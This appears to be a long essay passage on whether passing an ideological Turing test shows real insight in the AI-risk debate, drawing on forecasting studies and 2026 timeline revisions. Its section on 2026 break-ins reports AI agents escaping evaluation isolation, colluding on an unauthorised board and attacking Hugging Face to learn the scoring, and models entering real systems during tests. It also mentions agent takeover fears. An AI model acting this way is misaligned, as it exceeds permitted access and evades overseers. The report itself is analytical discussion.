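Pinker could make Smith's complaint if a pessimist told him to state the case for worry before criticising it. He would have to speak of machines that are simply more intelligent than people, although he denies that intelligence is a single quantity. But in a real test he would only be playing a part, and could go back to his own terms afterwards. Smith's complaint is therefore a good reason to ignore the taunt that someone *would* fail, but a much weaker reason to ignore an actual failure.

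He also asked what it would mean to understand a logically incoherent view. A man might believe both that AI systems are useless and that they will soon take most people's jobs. An imitator who repeats both beliefs may sound like a parody of him, while one who drops either belief will sound more sensible but misdescribe him.

How much this matters depends on the judges. Judges who hold both beliefs presumably either don't notice the conflict or tolerate it, so they might readily accept the faithful version. Outside judges, and judges who rate how persuasive an entry is, would be more likely to reject it.

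An expert who fails the test should be slow to blame the other side's inconsistency, because opponents often look less consistent than they are. Yudkowsky, for example, theorises that optimists picture a different AI for each question, which would make their view incoherent, but optimists would not recognise themselves in that description. Critics can also create an inconsistency by combining the views of several people. The pessimists in the 2023 study disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be a good sign, and anyone who attributed both opinions to one imaginary pessimist would have invented a contradiction that none of them need hold.

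### The complete and honest test

Aryeh Englander (2024) described a much stricter test in *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests*. Englander works on applied mathematics and AI at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and his doctoral research is on analysing risks under extreme uncertainty, especially existential risks from AI. In 2023 he had asked LessWrong readers for a "Steelman / Ideological Turing Test" of LeCun's argument, treating steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test as the same thing, although Bensinger wants to keep them separate.

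In Englander's test, imitators have to convince the observers and also meet four conditions:

1. They use no rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information.
2. They don't make the other side look irrational.
3. They can keep this up through very long debates in which experts question them closely.
4. They can respond in this way to any evidence or argument that they themselves would use against the view.

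Englander claims that nobody who has a decisive objection to a view can pass an ideological Turing test on it. Suppose Anna has a decisive objection to optimism about AI risk. If somebody raises it during the test, she has to reply as an optimist, honestly and without looking irrational. If the objection is decisive, no such reply exists, so she fails.

If she passes, she may still disagree with the optimists because she started from different assumptions about how likely a catastrophe was. But she can't have a decisive argument for her assumptions either, because somebody could have raised that argument too. Englander concludes that anyone who passes must accept that the other side is rational from some perspective.

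Anna's moderate estimate doesn't show whether she could pass the test. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, so she thinks it probably won't happen. But she could still think she has a decisive argument against an estimate of 0.1%, just as someone who expects not to roll a six can be certain that the chance of rolling one is higher than 0.1%.

A commenter granted that Englander had a decent argument for the claim as stated, but objected that it seemed to imply nobody is ever just plain wrong. Perhaps optimists would give up their view if they knew something that Anna knows, or perhaps they would keep it but have no sensible answer to her. In either case, she would fail the test even if she understood their position perfectly, because they would be the ones who lacked knowledge.

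The commenter is right, but someone who has missed a good answer can make the same excuse. If Anna gets stuck on a question, either optimists have no good reply or they have one she has never heard, and she will be tempted to believe they have none. Timothy Gowers might have got stuck this way if he had tried to pass as a pessimist in January 2025, before he realised that his objections already had standard replies.

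Organisers can check what Anna's failure shows by putting the same question to real optimists under the same conditions. If the optimists also struggle to answer, her failure doesn't count against her, and her objection looks stronger. If several of them answer well, she has found a gap in her knowledge of their case. But somebody has to judge which answers are good, and experts on AI risk disagree about that too.

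### Which failures count against an expert

Davis's excuse, that he lacks time, is fair for someone who hasn't studied a subject and doesn't ask others to rely on his opinion of it. Anna can't use that excuse, because people consult her for her ten years of study.

Giving reasons that optimists don't hold would count heavily against a test-taker who chose which optimist to play and had time to prepare. Leaving out one of their central reasons would be nearly as bad, since she can't have weighed a reason she doesn't know. A wrong answer to a new question should count only if real optimists largely agree on the right one. Wrong slang, a flat tone or a slow reply in a live chat should hardly count at all.

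Failing the test, even badly, would not make her estimate wrong. If her 30% rests on experiments with AI systems, the results are the same whether or not she can write like Pinker, so she doesn't have to suspend judgement as Mill would ask. But she could no longer claim to have considered the optimists' case and found it weak. If an equally capable colleague put the risk at 0.1%, she could not dismiss his figure as a mistake, because she would not know how he had reached it, and she should be less sure of her own. The same applies to a colleague who fails when writing as a pessimist.

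## Whether passing separates insight from entrenchment

Suppose Anna passes a live test and still puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%. She has a good claim to understand optimism, but an outsider who wants to rely on her still has to make the third inference, from understanding to insight, because an entrenched person might also have passed.

### Caplan's stronger claims

In the Econlib post that introduced the test, Caplan claimed that the ability to pass is a symptom of objectivity and wisdom, not just understanding. He also claimed that the test offers evidence about whether a position is correct. He wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if someone can correctly explain it and still disagrees with it. It is more likely to be correct if people who learn to explain it almost automatically come to agree with it, as he thinks they do with free trade. He added that the criterion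 is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

The claim about views is right in principle, but one critic's rejection of an argument is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound argument persuades 40% of the critics who come to understand it and an unsound one persuades 20%. Then 60% of informed critics reject the sound argument and 80% reject the unsound one. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound should lower that to 43% after meeting one informed critic who rejects it (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8)). Ten such critics would lower it to about 5%, but only if they had made up their minds independently. Anna and nine colleagues who rehearse the same replies together may provide little more evidence than Anna alone.

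Applying Caplan's rule fairly would also require counting converts, by finding everyone who came to understand a view and seeing what share accepted it. A pessimist who studies the optimists' case and finds it convincing becomes an optimist, so nobody counts her among the informed critics of optimism. Several of Caplan's commenters said that many libertarians can explain the left because they started there. Even a high share of converts would be weak evidence if doubters usually give up before they understand, as Philip Trammell argues they do.

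One commenter cited Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction writer and a socialist, as someone who can argue for a view he rejects. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave its annual award to two of his novels, and the commenter thought his libertarian characters argued as real libertarians do. By Caplan's rule, MacLeod's continued socialism counts slightly against libertarianism. But his convincing characters may show only that he is a good novelist. Actors and barristers can also present views convincingly without holding them, and this skill doesn't make them unusually objective about their own opinions.

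### When each side can explain the other

The rule is most useful when only one side understands the other. If optimists could explain pessimism but pessimists could not explain optimism, the optimists would have rejected a case they understood, while the pessimists might have rejected a caricature, so an outsider would have some reason to lean towards the optimists.

In the 2023 study, both groups could summarise most of the other's arguments, but they hardly changed their estimates. If both had also passed a proper blind test, each group's continued disagreement would count as evidence against the other's view. If the critics on each side were equally able, these two effects would roughly cancel, though an estimate in between, such as 3%, might start to look better than either group's.

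The outsider does learn that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement, which makes the other explanations more likely: different starting assumptions, different trust in theoretical arguments, or entrenchment on one or both sides. Anna learns something too, because if her colleague passes as a pessimist, she can no longer discount his 0.1% by saying that he doesn't know the arguments.

An outsider who trusted them equally could take the geometric mean of their odds, 3 to 7 and 1 to 999, which is about 1 to 48, or a probability of 2%. But this assumes that because both passed, their judgements are equally sound. If one of them is entrenched, the average gives an estimate held out of habit as much weight as an informed one.

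### Groups that teach their opponents' arguments

An entrenched person could pass most easily if their own side had taught them the opposing case. Two philosophers have described how this can happen.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side because nobody around them mentions it. In an echo chamber, they may hear the other side often but have learned to distrust anyone who belongs to it. He cites research showing that followers of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh read mainstream news but did not believe it. Exposure to the other side can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing, or even strengthen members' confidence, because their leaders had predicted what the outsiders would say.

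People in a bubble would fail an ideological Turing test because they wouldn't know what to write, but people in an echo chamber might well pass.

Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) explains how a speaker can prepare a listener to dismiss opposing evidence. The speaker tells her that something is true and that others will produce evidence against it, but that this evidence is either misleading or already accounted for. When she encounters the evidence, she sees no need to change her mind.

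Imagine that a mentor warned Anna about optimists in 2016. Before the warning, she thought an expert would call AI safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 30% of the time if it was dangerous. Starting from even odds, hearing an expert call it safe would have lowered her estimate of the danger from 50% to 25%. The mentor told her that these experts would say so 90% of the time in either case, because their careers depended on it. If she believes this, the expert's opinion leaves her at 50%. She may even trust the mentor more, since the prediction came true. (All these figures are invented.)

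Anna has made no mistake in her reasoning, because she should ignore the experts if her mentor was right about them. If the mentor was wrong, the error was in the warning. Begby accepts that such warnings can be useful as well as manipulative. A medical lecturer gives one when preparing students for bad arguments against vaccines. So does a pessimist who teaches newcomers the standard objections and replies, or an optimist who tells engineers to expect frightening stories from people with something to sell.

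Anna can pass the test just by repeating the optimists' arguments and leaving out the warning. Mill would have expected her to present those arguments badly, since she learned them from people who reject them. Long questioning might reveal this. If it did, entrenched people would pass less often than people with insight, but many would still pass.

The 2023 study offers weak evidence that both camps have part of what Nguyen describes. Each camp trusted its own kind of expert far more than the other camp's, though the pessimists gave the other camp's experts some weight. On Rosenberg and colleagues' measure, a sharp rise in superforecasters' worry was worth about a sixth as much to the median pessimist as a change of mind among alignment researchers.

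However, Nguyen defines an echo chamber by both unequal trust and the active discrediting of outsiders. Each camp also has respectable grounds for its preference, since superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions and alignment researchers know the subject.

### Whether knowledge makes people more one-sided

Passing takes knowledge, so it matters whether knowledgeable people reason more fairly than others. Two well-known lines of research suggested they reason less fairly.

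In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action as even-handedly as they could. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly looking for faults, and preferred sources on their own side when they could choose what to read. The students who knew the most about politics and those with the strongest opinions were the most one-sided, and their views tended to become more extreme.

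Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge risks, and his colleagues ran a neater experiment, published in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed about 1,100 Americans a table of results and asked what it meant. In one version the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

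Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved (223 / 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 / 128), so the cream seems to have made things worse. Most people see that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were less likely to make this mistake.

In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did about 45 percentage points better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. For people who were poor with numbers, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan's team concluded that people who are good with numbers accept the obvious answer when they like it and do the arithmetic only when they don't.

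Later work has weakened both findings. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and did not find that people became more extreme after reading evidence against their views. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested Kahan's idea on a large representative American sample and reported in 2023 that numerical ability was not associated with politically motivated reasoning.

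Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand had already found that the usual design does not separate political loyalty from prior beliefs about the facts. Loyalty may lead a Democrat to doubt a study that favours guns, but so may having read other studies that found the opposite. When the researchers separated the two, more sophisticated people were no more influenced by loyalty than others, but they relied more on their prior beliefs.

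Relying on earlier beliefs is sometimes right. A physicist who reads that someone has built a perpetual motion machine should look for the error, and the more physics she knows, the harder she should look. If Anna examines an optimistic result more critically than a pessimistic one, she could be doing what the physicist does or what Taber and Lodge's students did.

These experiments tested members of the public on party politics for a few minutes at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about people who have studied AI risk for ten years. They give no reason to assume that well-informed people are fair, but they also don't show that study makes people less fair.

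### What a pass is worth

How much an outsider should learn from a pass depends on how often each kind of person would pass. Nobody has measured this, so the following figures are illustrative.

Suppose the outsider begins with even odds that Anna's confidence comes mainly from insight. Suppose also that 80% of people with insight pass, because they have considered the other side's reasons, and that 60% of entrenched people pass, because many have learned those reasons to rebut them. Out of 200 experts, 100 of each kind, 80 people with insight and 60 entrenched people pass. The chance that someone who passes has insight is therefore 80 / 140, or 57%. Twenty people with insight and 40 entrenched people fail, so the chance that someone who fails has insight is 20 / 60, or 33%.

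Other pass rates give very different results:

| Pass rate with insight | Pass rate when entrenched | Chance of insight after a pass | Chance of insight after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

When the pass rates are equal, the outsider learns nothing about insight from a pass, however hard the test was. In the last row, a pass is evidence against insight. This could happen if one camp trained its most committed members to argue both sides, while people with insight had less practice.

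If 80% of people with insight pass and 60% of entrenched people do, a pass multiplies the odds of insight by only 4/3. An outsider who put the chance of insight at 20% would raise it to 25%. Going from 50% to 90% would take eight independent passes in a row. Repeated tests of the same person are far from independent, because someone who has learned to imitate optimists once can do it again.

Caplan may be right that passing is a symptom of objectivity in the weak sense that objective people pass more often, even if many others pass too. To find out how often each group passes, researchers would need to measure insight independently of the test. The debate experiment by Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck comes closest to this. They found no sign that students who convinced the judges changed their opinions more than those who didn't.

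### Measuring whether people change their minds

Insight, as defined here, is confidence that would change if the reasons for it changed. A better test would therefore give people new reasons and measure whether their confidence changes.

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives, extremists or no group in particular is more rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together supporters of each answer, who agreed to measure rigidity by how far people move their beliefs towards new evidence. It was the only measure left after they listed 44 that researchers had used and discarded any that one of them considered unfair.

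The researchers paired statements favouring the left with matching ones favouring the right, and chose sources that both sides trusted about equally, to keep the comparison fair. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, conservatives and people with extreme views updated their beliefs slightly less than others, but the effects were so small that they warned against broad claims. They did not study knowledge or the ability to pass an ideological Turing test, so the link between passing and updating is still untested.

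Evidence in the AI risk dispute is harder to interpret because people can decide after an event that it supports what they already believed. Experts could prevent this by writing down beforehand what would change their minds and by how much.

Anna might say that if AI systems show no sign of behaving differently under test by 2030, her estimate will fall from 30% to 15%. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance of seeing no such signs. Then she is also committed to raising her estimate to 40% if the signs do appear, since 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30. An entrenched person might agree to the fall but overlook the rise. In the 2023 study, participants gave estimates only for the case in which an event happened, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the estimates for the case in which it didn't. Asking participants for both would have been a simple way to check their consistency.

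An expert's promise to change their estimate after some event also means little if they think the event is very unlikely. In 2023 the median optimist said that two AI accidents with large and growing death tolls would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave such accidents only about a 0.25% chance by 2030. Experts should have to name some reasonably likely events that would change their estimates.

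Anna's past estimates could also be informative. A consistent forecaster's estimate should move as news arrives. By the time the answer is known, the squared changes should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is her starting estimate. For 30% that is 0.21. If a tenth of her uncertainty could have been resolved over the past ten years, the total so far should be about 0.021, which is what ten yearly moves of about 4.6 points would produce. Anna says she dropped one worry and took up another. If her old notes show that she fell to 20% when the first worry failed and climbed back when she found the second, that is good evidence of insight. If she took up the second worry the same week the first one failed and her estimate never moved, it looks more like habit.

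The same check would be unfair to her colleague. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. Even an optimist with excellent judgement would therefore usually have a record that shows little movement.

### Predicting what would move the other side

Anna could also try to predict what optimists would think after various events. The 2023 study shows how hard this might be. These are the median estimates that each group gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100 if something happened by 2030, with the estimate if it didn't happen in brackets:

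| Event by 2030 | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% (24%) | 0.12% (0.10%) |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% (23%) | 1% (0.10%) |
| AI changes the result of a democratic election on its own | 20% (21%) | 1% (0.10%) |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 40% (19%) | 0.20% (0.12%) |
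| Experts chosen by the pessimists accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% (24%) | 0.10% (0.10%) |

An imitator who knew only the arguments would probably get some of these wrong. A breakthrough in mathematics would hardly change optimists' views, since they had thought it more likely than pessimists did (20% against 10%), but Anna might expect it to frighten them by showing how fast AI is improving. A solution to alignment would make no difference to them because they weren't relying on one, though she might expect it to reassure them.

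To score her fairly, organisers would also need to ask real optimists to predict other optimists' answers, since members of a camp often disagree. The questions would have to be new, because anyone can now look up the old ones.

This is a harder test of understanding than an essay, but it doesn't test for insight directly. A well-trained member of an echo chamber could learn what persuades opponents as a salesman learns what persuades customers. Only the third step, changing her own estimate when she said she would, is evidence of whether her reasons affect what she believes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of people with insight keep such a promise and 30% of entrenched people do. If Anna had already passed the imitation test, keeping her promise would raise the chance that she has insight from 57% to 78%, and breaking it would lower the chance to 28%.

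### How the forecasts have fared

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, everyone had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so most. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists had put it at 8.6%.

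The pattern has continued. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Specialists also underestimated it, but by less.

This is some evidence against the optimists, since nine of the eleven optimists in the 2023 study were superforecasters. People who were surprised by how quickly AI improved should be less sure that dangerous AI is a long way off. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individuals in both groups were also less accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would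 change.

Someone can also be wrong without being entrenched. In 2023 the optimists said that AI progress in mathematics or programming would barely affect their estimates, so an optimist who accepts every recent result and stays at 0.1% is being consistent with what they said then.

Superforecasters seem to have responded to the evidence about speed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, superforecasters and experts predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had usually predicted slower progress than experts.

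That is a forecast of ability, though, and neither group's view of the danger follows from it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert panel that put the probability of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by the middle of the century. These experts answered a different question from the one the 2023 participants answered, so their figures can't show whether anyone has changed their mind.

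### The break-ins of 2026

The optimists said in 2023 what kind of evidence they wanted, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that theory did not sway them but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems several times.

METR investigated the best-known case in August. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to be isolated from each other but had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The company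 judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

These incidents resemble the demonstrations optimists asked for, but they don't settle the 2023 question about METR, which requires a finding that AI has all three abilities in the table above. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents may make such a finding more likely, but it is not itself a finding.

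Other questions from 2023 were vaguer. One asked whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior". A pessimist could say that agents that break into a company to improve their score are seeking power as a means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. An optimist could say that the agents were doing a hacking exercise in a badly built test. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. When forecasting, people who think dangerous AI is likely tend to imagine an alarming version of an event, while people who think it unlikely imagine a harmless one that only technically counts.

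In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician worried about AI risk, describes Paul Christiano's fear that a swarm of agents inside an AI company could take control of it. He compares such a takeover to the Hugging Face incident "on steroids". Someone who did not already expect a takeover could accept every fact about the incident and still reject the comparison.

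The timing of an optimist's reasons for staying calm matters a great deal. In 2023 one optimist, James, explained why a positive finding by METR would not worry him much. He said the abilities might be weak, might exist only as abilities, or might harm nobody, that the AI might be unable to improve itself, and that people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards. If James said the same about the break-ins, he would be applying a standard he had set three years earlier, whereas someone who first thought of these reasons in August 2026 might be making excuses.

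The researchers gave James and the other participants aliases. This probably helped them speak freely, but it also means outsiders can't check whether they reacted as they had forecast. The institute could ask all 22 for new estimates and compare these with what the participants had said they would think.

The optimists could keep their word without raising their estimates by many percentage points. The median optimist expected to be at only 1% even after the METR finding. A pessimist at 25% would think this absurdly low, but it would be ten times the optimist's earlier estimate.

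The pessimists' record needs the same scrutiny. One of their most informative questions was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, one of the five, sees a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible. This suggests that Christiano's worry hasn't halved, but his estimate is for one course of action, while the 2023 question was about what would happen all things considered. Settling that question also requires answers from the other four researchers.

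### Changes of mind about timelines

The most public change of mind in 2026 was about how soon very capable AI will arrive. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has hosted many of the people in this dispute, had been among the better-informed doubters. For a year and a half he had argued that AI models were limited in their usefulness because they could not learn on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

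Patel gives reasons that others can check. In about two years, AI had gone from failing at school mathematics to solving famous open problems, and he argues that AI research rewards the same kind of persistent search. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that work on well-defined tasks was going twice as fast as a year before, largely because of AI. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he went through his readers' objections and called many of them interesting and compelling.

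Patel's change of mind is what insight about timelines should look like. He knew the sceptical case because he had made it himself, and he dropped his conclusion when he thought the evidence had turned against it. But he changed his mind about *when* AI will surpass people, and someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and still think it will be safe. The two camps in the 2023 study largely agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100 but disagreed about the danger.

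Changing one's mind in public isn't proof of insight either. Many people shortened their timelines in the same few weeks, and some may have been following their friends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that a lot of them were correcting an earlier failure to update. He asks why they needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying about their own progress. A decent answer is that companies have reasons to exaggerate and METR doesn't. But without a statement someone made before the report, nobody can tell whether that person was waiting for independent evidence or for others to change their minds first.

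The group behind *AI 2027* has left a better record of its revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, according to the LessWrong post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said they planned to publish revisions every quarter and reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They listed the causes, including new measurements of how quickly AI was mastering longer tasks.

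In November, after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

These forecasters are pessimists, and in 2025 they lengthened their timelines, which made their own warnings look less urgent. An entrenched person would find that difficult, so the change is good evidence that their timelines respond to reasons. It is weaker evidence about their estimates of catastrophe, because someone can readily revise their dates and still refuse to reconsider what will happen then.

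In late November, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who had called the pessimists' stories unfalsifiable. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Their odds differ by a factor of a little over four. They also disagreed about how well powerful future AIs would treat people, and whether it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. This second disagreement bears much more on catastrophe than the first, but Patel's summary gives no numbers for it.

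For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check these predictions in a year. To learn whether either man is entrenched about the danger, outsiders would also need each to say now how much the results would change his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.
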